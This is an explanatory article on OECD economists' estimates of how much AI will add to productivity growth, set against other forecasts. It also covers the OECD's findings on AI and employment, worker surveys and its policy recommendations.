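# OECD estimates of AI's effect on productivity and jobs, and the gradual change they assume

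## What has the OECD estimated?

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental organisation of about forty mostly rich countries that compiles statistics, compares its members' policies and publishes economic forecasts. Since 2024 a small group of its economists, chiefly Francesco Filippucci, Peter Gal and Matthias Schief, has estimated how much artificial intelligence will add to productivity growth over ten years. Their estimates range from about a quarter of a percentage point a year to a little over one percentage point, well above the lowest forecasts by other economists and well below the highest.

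Most of these figures come from working papers, which the OECD publishes under their authors' names with a standard notice that they should not be treated as the official view of the OECD or its members. So when a newspaper reports that "the OECD estimates" some gain from AI, the figure is often the work of a few economists on the OECD's staff. The *OECD Economic Outlook*, the organisation's main forecasting publication, is closer to an institutional view. The OECD (2026) issued the June 2026 edition under the responsibility of its Secretary-General, with a note that it "does not necessarily reflect the official views of OECD Member countries".

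### Two measures of productivity

Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP), which some OECD publications call multifactor productivity, is output for a given amount of labour and capital, so it measures how efficiently an economy uses both. If a bakery buys a second oven and each baker makes more bread, labour productivity rises, but TFP may not, because the bakery is also using more capital. If the bakers instead make more bread with the same oven by doing the work in a better order, both measures rise.

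Economists express AI's contribution to either measure as the number of percentage points it adds to the annual growth rate. If labour productivity would have grown by 1.0% a year without AI and grows by 1.5% with it, AI has added 0.5 percentage points.

The choice of measure matters a good deal when comparing the OECD figures, because the same improvement looks about half as large again in labour productivity as it does in TFP. The reason is investment. A textbook description of an economy's output is

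output = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where K is capital, L is labour, A is TFP, and α is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, roughly one-third in rich countries. It follows that labour productivity grows at the rate of TFP plus α times the growth of capital per worker. Now let TFP rise. Machines and software earn a better return than before, so firms buy more of them, and in the long run capital per worker grows as fast as output per worker. Write g for the growth of labour productivity and a for the growth of TFP. Then g = a + αg, which gives g = a/(1−α), or one and a half times a when α is one-third.

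### The estimates from 2024 to 2026

The series begins with *Miracle or Myth?*, a November 2024 working paper on the United States by Filippucci, Gal and Schief. They took gains that experiments had found for individual workers, scaled them by how much of the economy's work AI can speed up and how many firms are likely to use it, and added up the results across sectors. Their main estimates are that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth over ten years, or 0.4 to 0.9 points a year to labour productivity growth. Both ranges describe the same gain. The labour productivity range is about one and a half times the TFP range because it includes the effect of investment that firms have yet to make, so the TFP range is closer to the effect of AI by itself.

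In June 2025 the group extended the work to the whole G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*. The estimates again cover ten years, but the main measure is labour productivity. The economists estimate that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and the United Kingdom, and 0.2 to 0.8 points in Italy and Japan. They attribute the gap partly to the American and British economies specialising more in finance, information technology and other knowledge-intensive services, where AI can speed up more of the work. The rest comes from adoption, meaning the share of firms that use AI regularly in their core business, which the economists assume will grow at different speeds in different countries. Italy's lower estimate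 therefore partly reflects an assumption about how quickly Italian firms will adopt AI, and would rise if they adopted it as quickly as American firms.

For the United States, the upper estimate of labour productivity growth rose from 0.9 to 1.3 percentage points in seven months, while the lower estimate stayed at 0.4. The G7 paper highlights refinements to the adoption inputs. The economists made measures of current AI use comparable across countries and updated the path they expect adoption to follow. A change of nearly half a point from revised inputs is large relative to the estimates, which is a reason not to put much weight on their first decimal place.

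The OECD's ranges span different scenarios. They are not statistical margins of error, so they give no probability that the true figure lies inside them. *AI and future growth* (Conversable Economist, 2026) quotes the OECD's explanation that the most conservative scenario, with slow adoption, yields 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of labour productivity growth a year, depending on the country. The figure of 1.3 points requires adoption as fast as that of mobile phones, together with "expanded" AI capabilities, by which the OECD economists mean the language models of 2023 with additional software built on top.

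A further OECD paper, *AI meets trade* (2026), estimates the gain in real income per person from AI over the next decade across OECD and G20 economies, using a model in which countries trade with one another. Income gains can differ from productivity gains because a country may benefit from foreign firms' use of AI through cheaper imports, and may pass some of its own gain to foreign customers through lower export prices. The paper's estimates are therefore not directly comparable with the productivity figures. Even in its central scenario, the expected gains vary widely between countries.

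### The Economic Outlook of December 2026

The newest estimate is in the *Economic Outlook* that the OECD published on 4 December 2026 (in French, *Perspectives économiques de l'OCDE, Volume 2026 Numéro 2*), which has a chapter on the economic effects and potential of AI. The estimate is 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points a year, which looks like a downward revision from the 1.3 points of the year before.

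Most of the apparent drop disappears when the estimates use the same measure. According to Xinhua's *La croissance mondiale devrait s'établir à 3,2% en 2026 (OCDE)* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, the range refers to multifactor productivity (TFP). The agency's English version, *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026), has only "productivity", so a reader could easily compare 0.6 with 1.3. The range should be compared with the 2024 paper's 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP, which is almost the same.

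The OECD may still have lowered the top of its range, since the G7 paper's 1.3 points of labour productivity correspond to nearly 0.9 points of TFP. However, that figure applies only to countries with high exposure to AI, such as the United States and the United Kingdom, and Xinhua does not say which countries the *Outlook*'s range covers. If it covers only the United States, the OECD has become more cautious about the best case, but if it covers a wider group, the OECD need not have changed its view. On the same conversion, the G7 paper's full ranges are roughly 0.3 to 0.9 points of TFP for the United States and the United Kingdom, and 0.1 to 0.5 for Italy and Japan, so a typical figure for a mixed group would fall near 0.2 to 0.6. A wider group seems more likely because the *Outlook* covers every OECD member, but the press reports do not confirm this.

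| Publication | Economy | TFP, points a year | Labour productivity, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Miracle or Myth?*, November 2024 | United States | 0.25 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.9 |
| G7 paper, June 2025 | United States, United Kingdom | (0.3 to 0.9) | 0.4 to 1.3 |
| G7 paper, June 2025 | Italy, Japan | (0.1 to 0.5) | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| *Economic Outlook*, December 2026 | not specified in press reports | 0.2 to 0.6 | (0.3 to 0.9) |

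*Figures in brackets are conversions at the ratio of one and a half to one.*

Xinhua reports that current adoption could bring the *Outlook*'s gains of 0.2 to 0.6 points, provided that AI use becomes more widespread and more intensive. So far, fewer than 10% of people use AI every day in their work, and most firms that have adopted it have not reorganised their operations around it. The range is therefore an estimate of potential gains, not of what AI already contributes. The OECD says growth could exceed its central forecast if the productivity gains arrive faster.

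That forecast, of 3.3% world growth in both 2027 and 2028, already reflects AI in another way, through investment. Xinhua reports that the OECD found the boom in AI investment has supported growth, along with production and trade in the supply chains behind it. Building a data centre adds to output in the year of construction, whether or not it later helps anyone work more efficiently. The productivity estimates concern that later effect, so a strong year or a collapse in AI investment would not by itself show whether they are right.

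### How large the gains are

Small increases in annual productivity growth compound over time. Suppose the average worker in an economy produces $100,000 worth of goods and services a year, and labour productivity would grow by 0.6% a year without AI. After ten years, the worker would produce about $106,200 a year. If AI added 0.4 percentage points to annual growth, the worker would instead produce about $110,500, or 4% more than without AI. An extra 0.9 points would raise output to about $116,100, or 9% more, and an extra 1.3 points would raise it to about $120,700, or 14% more.

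Conversable Economist applies the top estimate to a US gross domestic product of about $32 trillion and gets an additional $416 billion after one year. If the same amount were added each year for ten years, annual output at the end of the decade would be well over $4 trillion higher than it otherwise would have been, measured at today's size of the economy. A ten-year estimate does not imply that growth stays higher in the eleventh year. If the extra growth stopped then, output per worker would remain 14% above its old path.

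The 0.6% in the example is the G7's average annual labour productivity growth from 2014 to 2023, according to OECD figures that Conversable Economist quotes. An extra 0.4 percentage points would raise that rate by two-thirds, to 1.0%, and an extra 1.3 points would more than triple it, to 1.9%. Even the modest estimates look substantial partly because growth was so weak over that decade. Rich countries have had productivity growth of 1.9% a year before.

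Information technology is a more demanding comparison. Economists regard it as a general-purpose technology, meaning one used across most of the economy, as electricity was before it. They credit it with contributing 1 to 1.5 points a year to US productivity growth for about a decade from the mid-1990s. Some of that gain came from firms buying computers, so it is best compared with the OECD's labour-productivity figures. Only the upper part of the range for the United States and Britain, from 1.0 to 1.3 points, overlaps with the gains from information technology. The 2024 range and the range for Italy and Japan fall entirely below them. In the most favourable of the OECD scenarios, then, AI would raise productivity over ten years by about as much as computers and the internet did.

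A gain of this size would take several years to detect in official statistics. The OECD's *Productivity growth in a challenging global environment* (2026) reports that labour productivity growth in the European Union rose from 0.2% in 2024 to 1.4% in 2025. That increase of 1.2 percentage points is three times the 0.4 points at the bottom of the American range and nearly as large as the 1.3 at the top. A single good year could come from AI or from the business cycle. Distinguishing the two would require comparing an average over several years with a careful estimate of what would have happened without AI.

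## How does a 30% gain on a task become less than one point of growth a year?

AI speeds up only some of the work in an economy, only some firms will use it for that work within ten years, and the gain is spread over the decade. The OECD economists calculate the effect for each sector.

### From a task to a sector

The calculation for a single sector is

ten-year gain in TFP = task-level gain × exposure × adoption

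The task-level gain is how much more productive AI makes a worker at a specific task. Exposure is the share of the sector's tasks that AI could speed up substantially, and adoption is the share of firms that use AI regularly. The economists adapted this approach from Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) applied a similar formula to the whole US economy.

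The 30% gain on a task comes from experiments. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied call-centre staff, most of them in the Philippines, and found that an AI assistant helped them resolve about 14% more customer problems per hour. Sida Peng and colleagues gave software developers GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code, and the developers finished a coding task in 56% less time. The OECD economists use 30% for every sector, roughly the average of the three most precise estimates. They chose a cautious figure because AI may help less in ordinary workplaces than in experiments.

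Some published studies report extra output and others report time saved. A worker who needs 40% less time for each task can complete 1/(1 − 0.40) = 1.67 times as many, a gain of 67%. *Supplemental Appendix to "Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI"*, by Filippucci, Gal and Schief, converts the results of all seven studies it reviews to extra output. The average gain is then 57%, or 41% without the coding studies, and both are above the assumed 30%.

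The OECD economists base their measure of exposure on *GPTs are GPTs* (2024), in which Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published ratings of the work activities in O*NET, a US database that describes what each occupation involves. A task counts as exposed if AI could cut the time it takes by at least half. The baseline ratings assume the language models of 2023 on their own, and a broader set assumes expanded capabilities. The economists calculate the exposed share of tasks in each occupation, then average across the occupations in a sector. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* puts exposure in knowledge-intensive services such as finance at 50% on the baseline ratings and 80% on the broader ones. In manual sectors such as construction, the figures are about 10% and 30%.

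A task counts as exposed if AI could halve the time it takes, which would raise output per hour by 100%, not 30%. The mismatch may arise because the raters judged what AI could do for a task, while the experiments measured what workers achieved with it.

To estimate adoption, the economists looked at how earlier general-purpose technologies spread among US firms. They counted from when each technology became easy to use, which they date to the electric motor for electricity, the IBM PC for computers and ChatGPT for AI. Ten years later, about 23% of firms were using electricity, and about 40% were using computers and the internet. These are the low and high adoption rates in the 2024 paper. Multiplying by them means assuming that a firm with AI uses it for all its exposed tasks and that other firms do not use it at all. Official surveys do not record how many exposed tasks firms perform with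 AI, so the economists treat regular use in the core business as the closest available measure.

The following example is illustrative, using rounded exposure figures.

| Sector | Exposure | Adoption | Ten-year gain in TFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, low case | 50% | 23% | 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.23 = 3.5% |
| Finance, high case | 80% | 40% | 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.40 = 9.6% |
| Construction, low case | 10% | 23% | 0.30 × 0.10 × 0.23 = 0.7% |
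| Construction, high case | 30% | 40% | 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.40 = 3.6% |

Even in the high case, finance gains less than a third of the original 30% over ten years. But in *The Economic productivity gains through artificial intelligence* (2024), Filippucci, Gal and Schief themselves project ten-year gains as high as 15% to 20% in knowledge-intensive services. These figures probably come from a scenario in which such services adopt AI faster than the rest of the economy. At 80% exposure, gains that large would require 63% to 83% of firms in the sector to use AI.

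### Adding up the sectors

The five most exposed sectors make up about a quarter of the US economy. If they all gained as much as finance in the example, and the rest of the economy gained only as much as construction, total TFP would rise by 1.4% over ten years in the low case and 5.1% in the high case, or about 0.14 and 0.5 points a year. The OECD's figures for the United States are somewhat higher, at 0.25 to 0.6 points, partly because sectors such as education and retail have more exposed tasks than construction does.

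Sectors also buy from each other. If AI makes law firms more productive and their fees fall, banks and builders can produce the same output at lower cost. Economists account for this with Hulten's theorem, which holds for small changes in an efficient economy. They multiply each sector's TFP growth by its sales as a share of GDP, then add up the results to get total TFP growth. Sales include what a sector sells to other firms, so the shares add up to more than 100%. If a sector contributes 10% of GDP but has sales equal to 18% of GDP, a 5% rise in its TFP adds 0.5% to total TFP directly and another 0.4% through cheaper inputs for its customers. The second amount is the input-output multiplier effect.

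Hulten's theorem is an approximation because it holds the shares fixed. The OECD economists therefore add a correction:

growth of total TFP = Σ λᵢ × (growth of TFP in sector i) + Baumol effect

where λᵢ is sector i's sales divided by GDP at the start, and Σ means the sum over all sectors. The Baumol effect, after the economist William Baumol, is usually negative. When a sector becomes much more productive, its prices fall. If customers do not buy much more of its output in response, they spend less on it overall, and the sector shrinks as a share of the economy. Slow-improving sectors then count for more in total growth. *Miracle or Myth?* offers an example from American computer and electronics manufacturing. Between 1995 and 2007 that industry's TFP rose by around 800%, yet its share of the economy fell from 2.2% to 1.7%.

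The size of the Baumol effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch to whatever has become relatively cheaper. At an elasticity of one, they buy just enough extra to keep each sector's share of spending constant, so there is no Baumol effect. Below one, the fast-improving sector's share of spending falls.

It might seem that the damage comes from workers leaving the fast-improving sector, so that keeping them there would help. In the OECD model, keeping them there makes the Baumol effect worse. Take an economy that divides its workers and spending equally between legal services and care, and suppose AI doubles productivity in legal services but does nothing for care. With an elasticity of one, total output would rise by 41%. The appendix's simplified model gives these results for an elasticity of one-half:

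| | Workers can move | Workers cannot move |
|---|---|---|
| Share of workers in legal services | falls from 50% to 41% | stays at 50% |
| Legal services' share of the economy | falls from 50% to 41% | falls from 50% to 33% |
| Rise in total output | 37% | 33% |

If the lawyers have to stay in legal services, fees must fall a long way before clients will buy all the extra advice they produce. If some of them can retrain as carers, a productivity gain in legal services alone also gives people more care. The same applies to capital.

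The last step converts the TFP gain to a labour productivity gain by multiplying it by about 1.5, the long-run ratio between the two. Using that ratio for a ten-year estimate assumes that investment catches up within the decade.

### The five scenarios

The 2024 paper has three main scenarios, which produce its headline range, and two with more extreme assumptions. The results below are for US TFP growth.

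| Scenario | Task-level gain | Exposure | Adoption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low adoption | 30% | Baseline | 23% | About 0.25 points a year |
| High adoption and expanded capabilities | 30% | Expanded | 40% | Up to 0.6 points a year |
| The same, with uneven gains and frictions | 30% | Expanded | 40% on average, faster in knowledge-intensive sectors | Up to 0.6 points a year, after a negative Baumol effect |
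| Very large, concentrated gains, with frictions | 100% in the most exposed sectors, 14% elsewhere | Baseline | 40% | Baumol effect removes a third of the gain |
| AI combined with robots, with frictions | 30% | Expanded, plus physical tasks | 40% | Larger than in the main scenarios, with no Baumol effect |

"Frictions" means that demand responds little to prices and that workers and capital cannot change sector. In the two scenarios without frictions, the elasticity of substitution is close to one, and workers and capital can move freely between sectors.

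The concentrated scenario is modelled on the computer boom of the 1990s, when productivity rose by several hundred per cent in the industries that made computers and software but changed little in much of the economy. The economists describe its main assumption in two ways. Their slides list 100% as a task-level gain in the three most exposed sectors, which at 50% exposure and 40% adoption would raise a sector's TFP by 20%. *The Economic productivity gains through artificial intelligence* assumes that TFP itself rises by 100% in the four most exposed sectors, a much larger shock. The finding that the Baumol effect removes a third of the gain is therefore better evidence of the effect's direction than of its likely size.

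In the robot scenario, the economists also count physical work as exposed. They measure this exposure by the share of a sector's workers in jobs with a lot of routine manual tasks. Farming and construction then gain along with finance. No sector falls far behind, so the Baumol effect disappears even though the frictions remain.

The group's later work suggests that the Baumol effect matters less than adoption and exposure. In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) repeat the exercise for 65 US industries and estimate that AI could add up to 0.9 points a year to TFP growth. They find that the Baumol effect is large only when demand responds little to prices and workers and capital can't move freely.

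### What the G7 paper changed

To extend the estimates to seven countries, the economists needed comparable figures for how many firms use AI now. National surveys differ in their questions, the periods they cover and the sizes of firm they include. The results also depend heavily on what counts as use. In 2024 about 14% of European firms used AI in some way, but only about 3% used it in their core business. In the United States the figures were 9% and 4%. The economists adjusted the survey results to measure core use as consistently as they could. For the United Kingdom and Japan, whose surveys were too different or incomplete, they estimated adoption from digital infrastructure, skills and the mix of industries.

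They then replaced the single adoption rates of 23% and 40% with S-shaped curves, on which adoption starts slowly, speeds up and levels off as most firms come to use the technology. A standard curve of this kind is

adoption in year t = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

where k sets the speed and m is the year in which half of all firms have adopted. In each scenario the economists give every country a curve of the same shape, and the country's current adoption determines how far along it the country is. Small differences today can therefore become large ones. If 7% of firms in one country use AI now and 60% do so in ten years, a country that starts at 2% on the same curve reaches only 29%. A gap of 5 percentage points has grown to 31, although it would eventually close as both countries approached full adoption.

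The G7 paper uses three paths for AI adoption. The slow path follows electricity, the medium path follows computers and the internet, and the fast path follows mobile phones. Mobile phone adoption reached 60% after ten years, but that figure is for individuals because the economists had no data for firms. Depending on the path, AI adoption in 2034 reaches 30% to about 60% in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and Germany, and 15% to 50% in France, Italy and Japan.

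| Path | Exposure | Labour productivity, points a year across the G7 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Baseline | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Medium | Expanded | 0.5 to 1.0 |
| Fast | Expanded | 0.8 to 1.3 |

The medium path's maximum is close to the 2024 paper's 0.9 points, so most of the increase to 1.3 comes from adding the mobile phone path rather than from better data on current use.

The five sectors most exposed to AI make up about 25% of the economy in the United States and 23% in the United Kingdom, but only around 15% in Germany, Italy and Japan. Germany's adoption is similar to America's, but its industry mix leaves less work for AI to speed up. In the larger group of countries that *AI meets trade* covers, however, differences in adoption explain more of the variation than differences in industry mix.

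*AI meets trade* also changes the formula. It multiplies by the increase in adoption over the decade, while the earlier papers used the level at the end. If adoption rises from 4% to 40%, the new formula uses 36 percentage points instead of 40, which leaves out any gains that firms have already made. This lowers the estimate by a tenth in that case, and by more for countries that already use AI widely.

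### Why other economists get 0.1 or 1.5 points

Acemoglu estimates that AI will add about 0.1 points a year to labour productivity growth. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, in *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (2024), estimate about 1 point, and Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs estimate 1.5. All three estimates start from evidence on how much AI helps individual workers or firms, and they differ mostly because they multiply that gain by different numbers.

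Acemoglu counts 19.9% of tasks as exposed and assumes that firms can profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. The saving on each is close to the OECD's 30%. Acemoglu then multiplies by 57%, labour's share of the cost of the tasks concerned, on the grounds that AI saves labour but not capital. With a 30% saving, the result is 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.30 × 0.57 = 0.8% over ten years, or about 0.08 points of TFP a year. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) notes that Acemoglu is also cautious because most of the evidence on savings comes from tasks that are relatively easy for AI.

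Changing these inputs one at a time shows how the OECD gets a larger figure:

| Calculation | TFP, points a year |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs, with a 30% saving | 0.08 |
| Without the 57% labour share | 0.14 |
| Also with adoption of 40% | 0.24 |
| Also with exposure of 40% | 0.48 |

*These are illustrative calculations for the economy as a whole, without links between sectors.*

The OECD economists leave out the labour share because they interpret the experiments differently. When a programmer finishes a task sooner, the computer and the office are also free sooner, so the same labour and capital together produce more. That is a gain in TFP, so it doesn't need to be reduced by labour's share. The argument is convincing for office work, where people and equipment are busy for the same hours, and most of the projected gains are in office-based sectors. It is weaker where expensive machinery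 runs all day however quickly people finish the paperwork.

Aghion and Bunel keep Acemoglu's formula, including the labour share, but draw on other studies for higher values of three inputs: the share of tasks exposed to AI, the share of those tasks that firms can profitably automate, and the saving on each task. Their estimate of 1 point of labour productivity growth a year corresponds to nearly 0.7 points of TFP growth. If the saving stayed at 30%, firms would have to use AI profitably on about 40% of all tasks to produce that growth, compared with 4.6% in Acemoglu's estimate.

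A much larger task-level gain can also raise the estimate. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reruns Acemoglu's calculation with a gain of 175%, projected from experiments with successive AI models. Multiplying that gain by 19.9% of tasks and a labour share of 57% gives a rise in productivity of about 20% over ten years, or 1.8 points a year. However, this calculation does not account for adoption. Including Acemoglu's adoption figure of 23% would reduce the rise to 4.6%, or about 0.45 points a year, which is still several times Acemoglu's result.

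Goldman Sachs uses a simpler method that does not model how sectors interact. Briggs and Kodnani start from studies of firms in which adopting AI raised annual growth in output per worker by about 2.6 percentage points. That compounds to 29% over ten years, almost the same as the OECD's task-level gain. But their economy-wide estimate of 1.5 points is 58% of 2.6, as if well over half of all workers received the full gain. In the OECD's 2024 paper, AI speeds up only 32% of the work even in a sector like finance, because 80% of the work is exposed to AI and the adoption rate is 40%. The Goldman Sachs estimate also covers the ten years after AI is in widespread use, whereas the OECD's ten years include the period before most firms adopt it.

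## What does the OECD say about jobs, and what policies follow?

Output per worker can rise because workers produce more or because firms employ fewer of them, so the productivity estimates don't show how AI will affect jobs. The OECD covers jobs separately, chiefly in its annual *Employment Outlook*. Since 2023 the OECD has reported little sign that AI is reducing total employment, although its newest surveys point to greater risks for junior and low-skilled workers.

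### The Employment Outlook 2023

The OECD's main statement on AI and work is the *Employment Outlook* of July 2023. It warned that member countries "may be on the verge of a technological revolution" (OECD, 2023), but its chapter on employment is titled *No signs of slowing labour demand (yet)*. The OECD suggested that job losses had not appeared because few firms were using AI, and because firms that wanted fewer staff often waited for people to resign or retire instead of dismissing them. If both explanations are right, losses could grow as more firms adopt AI, and the first sign would be a fall in the number of vacancies that firms advertise.

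In the OECD chapter *Artificial intelligence, job quality and inclusiveness*, Andrew Green, Angelica Salvi del Pero and Annelore Verhagen expect wages to rise for workers whose skills complement AI, but say wages could fall for workers left with a smaller share of tasks after automation. An accountant who uses AI to prepare figures and spends the extra time advising clients might earn more, while a clerk who mostly prepared the figures might earn less. They think many workers will notice AI through changes in their tasks and working conditions rather than through losing a job. Some of those changes may be unwelcome. The news outlet TRENDS MENA quotes an OECD warning that AI could leave workers with "a higher-paced work environment".

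The OECD's summary of the 2023 edition refers to the "short- to medium-term evolution of AI" and gives no target year. It covers AI as of early 2023, when the output of the best systems had become hard to distinguish from human work in some areas. The evidence on employment necessarily predates most firms' first trials of language models. The summary contains no scenario in which AI replaces most human work.

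### What the 27% figure means

The best-known estimate from the 2023 edition is that occupations at the highest risk of automation accounted for about 27% of employment in OECD countries in 2019. It builds on a 2022 working paper by Lassébie and Quintini, *What skills and abilities can automation technologies replicate*. They asked AI experts how easily technology could replicate each of about 100 skills and abilities, then used the O*NET database to see which of these each occupation requires. An occupation is in the highest-risk group if it relies on more than 25 skills and abilities that the experts rated easy to automate.

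The 27% figure covers automation technologies in general, including robots and ordinary software as well as AI. The OECD's *Using AI in the workplace* introduces the figure with the phrase "Taking the effect of AI into account", which a reader could take to mean that AI alone threatens 27% of jobs.

The figure is also not a forecast of job losses, because it has no date attached and doesn't account for whether automation would be cheaper than paying people or how many firms would choose it. It is closer to what the productivity model calls exposure than to exposure multiplied by adoption. The cut-off also matters, since an occupation that relies on 26 easily automated skills is counted in full while one that relies on 24 is left out.

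Lassébie and Quintini estimate that only 18% to 27% of the skills and abilities required in the highest-risk occupations are easy to automate, and they expect these jobs to change rather than disappear. The lower end of that range is below the cut-off of 25 in 100, perhaps because the working paper and the *Outlook* count skills differently. The 27% here is a share of the skills within a job and is unrelated to the 27% of employment.

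High-skill jobs can be the most exposed to AI even though low- and middle-skill jobs are most at risk of automation. This is because exposure depends on how much of the work AI could speed up, while automation risk depends on how many of the skills any technology could replace and what remains for a person to do. A lawyer's job is highly exposed because AI can help search case law and draft contracts, but the job also involves negotiating and winning a client's trust, which the experts considered hard to automate. A language model does little for a machine operator, but robots and control software can replace many of the operator's manual and routine skills. This is also why the OECD found that countries with more manufacturing and routine work have a larger share of jobs at risk.

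This reasoning holds only while the skills that experts rated as hard to automate remain so, and the experts gave their ratings before ChatGPT existed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) note in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that AI systems solved 4.4% of the problems on SWE-Bench, a software engineering test, in 2023 and 71.7% in 2024. Experts asked the same questions today would probably rate more of a professional's skills as easy to automate, and some high-skill occupations could cross the cut-off.

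### What employers and workers report

The OECD first surveyed employers and workers about AI in early 2022, questioning over 5,000 workers and over 2,000 employers in finance and manufacturing in Austria, Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Four in five workers said AI had improved their performance, and three in five said it had made work more enjoyable. Workers whose employers collected data about them through AI were less happy. According to the OECD's *AI and work*, 62% of these workers in finance and 56% in manufacturing felt more pressure to perform, and over half in each sector worried about privacy and about biased decisions.

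These results predate ChatGPT, which came out that November, so they describe a different technology from the one most office workers now use. They also cover only two sectors and leave out the experiences of people who had already lost their jobs to AI.

The OECD repeated the surveys in 2026 with over 22,000 workers and over 8,000 employers in 13 countries, and covered more sectors. Only five of the original seven countries took part again, without Canada and France, so a simple comparison of the two sets of results would mix changes in AI with changes in the sample. The OECD published a brief on the job findings on 1 December 2026. Коммерсантъ's *ИИ редко приводит к увольнениям* (2026), an article in a Russian business newspaper whose title means "AI rarely leads to dismissals", reports the main numbers, which it describes as preliminary:

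| Group | Finding |
|---|---|
| Employers using AI | 39% increased staff over the past year and 11% cut staff |
| Other employers | 12% cut staff |
| Employers using AI | 71% expect it to have no effect on staff numbers in the next year |
| Employers that cut staff because of AI | 38% froze hiring, 28% dismissed people and 31% did both |
| Employers that linked staff cuts to AI | 47% said the cuts hit junior staff harder than experienced staff |
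| Workers | 8% knew of AI-related cuts at their employer |
| Workers | 16% seriously feared losing their job to AI within a year |

The similar shares of employers cutting staff, 11% and 12%, are weak evidence that AI eliminates no jobs. Growing firms may be more likely to adopt AI, and they could hire fewer people because of it and still report an increase in staff. The figures on how firms made cuts are more informative, though they come from a small group of employers. Counting firms that did both, 69% froze hiring and 59% dismissed people. A hiring freeze mainly hurts people looking for work, and surveys of existing employees miss many of them.

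The OECD's December brief, *The employment impact of AI*, concludes that AI is not displacing workers on a wide scale. It adds that the risk of displacement appears larger for early-career workers, low-skilled workers and employees of large firms.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten similarly saw no effect of AI on employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years, but over the next three, the executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% on average, with output up 0.8% and employment down 0.7%. That is nearly half a percentage point of productivity growth a year, near the lower end of the OECD's range for the United States. About half of the productivity gain would come from employing fewer people.

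### Has the evidence changed since 2023?

The OECD's position on total employment has hardly changed. In the June 2026 *Economic Outlook*, quoted by Lichtenberg (2026) in *OECD warns of ‘scarring effects,’ recession scenarios*, the OECD found "no signs of widespread labour displacement" from AI at the industry level. In most economies, vacancies had grown more in the industries most exposed to AI than in others. Xinhua reports that in the December edition the OECD again found no evidence that AI adoption had reduced overall employment. Neither finding shows what is happening to young people, because an industry can keep the same number of workers while hiring fewer beginners.

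The OECD (2026) concluded in its July 2026 *Employment Outlook* that language models have so far played a limited role in young people's difficulties. This extends the 2023 finding to a group that had become a particular concern. The discussion includes no new estimate of automation risk.

The argument depends on timing. Firms began using language models intensively between mid-2023 and early 2024, judging by how quickly they recruited people with AI skills. Unemployment among recent graduates had been rising relative to the rest of the working-age population since before the pandemic, and that trend did not change at that point. For young people without a degree, the gap started to widen in the United States in early 2024, as it might if AI were responsible, but it narrowed in Australia from mid-2024 and stayed flat in Canada and the euro area. The number of job advertisements for highly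 exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones also showed no break at the end of 2023, and the OECD found none for junior positions in the United States either.

This method would detect a sudden change much more easily than a gradual one. Hiring of AI specialists is also only a rough guide to how many ordinary employees use AI. The OECD calls the conclusion preliminary and accepts that averages may hide large effects in particular occupations.

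Payroll data give more cause for concern. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from ADP, the largest American payroll software provider, and found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The OECD's objection to such studies is that exposed jobs cluster in sectors such as information and finance, where firms cut hiring quickly when the economy weakens or borrowing becomes expensive. Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly meet this objection by controlling for shocks to each firm, but their estimate would still overstate AI's effect if struggling firms stop hiring junior programmers before they stop hiring receptionists.

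Danish records allow a more direct test because they show which firms use AI. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) finds that by late 2025, employment at firms that adopted AI in 2023 had fallen 11% relative to its earlier path, compared with other firms. The gap came from lower hiring, not layoffs, and was largest in exposed occupations. It came entirely from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, whereas the OECD's surveys point to greater risk at large employers. These small firms employ too few people to affect total employment in Denmark, so the result is compatible with the OECD's statements about whole economies. However, stable totals offer limited reassurance, since the effect could become visible as more firms adopt AI.

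### From findings to policy advice

The OECD's productivity papers treat adoption as the main way governments can influence the gains from AI, so most of their policy advice aims to raise it. They also recommend measures to help workers move between sectors, because AI will improve some sectors much more than others. The *Employment Outlook* focuses more on how employers use AI.

| Aim | Advice | Reasoning |
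|---|---|---|
| Faster adoption | Training in digital and AI skills | Firms without skilled staff adopt AI late or make little use of it |
| Faster adoption | Digital infrastructure | Firms need fast connections and computing power to run AI in their core business |
| Faster adoption | Access to data | Smaller firms often lack the data they need to adapt AI to their work |
| Faster adoption | Competition | Rivalry among suppliers keeps AI affordable, and rivalry among users pushes slow firms to adopt it |
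| Faster adoption | Legal clarity | Firms hesitate when they do not know who is liable for an AI system's mistakes |
| Wider gains | Retraining and easier movement between sectors | Total output rises more when workers can leave sectors that need fewer of them |
| Better work | Social dialogue, meaning consultation with workers and unions | Workers report better outcomes where employers consult them |
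| Better work | Rules on privacy, bias, transparency and accountability | Employers can use AI to monitor staff too closely or make unfair decisions |

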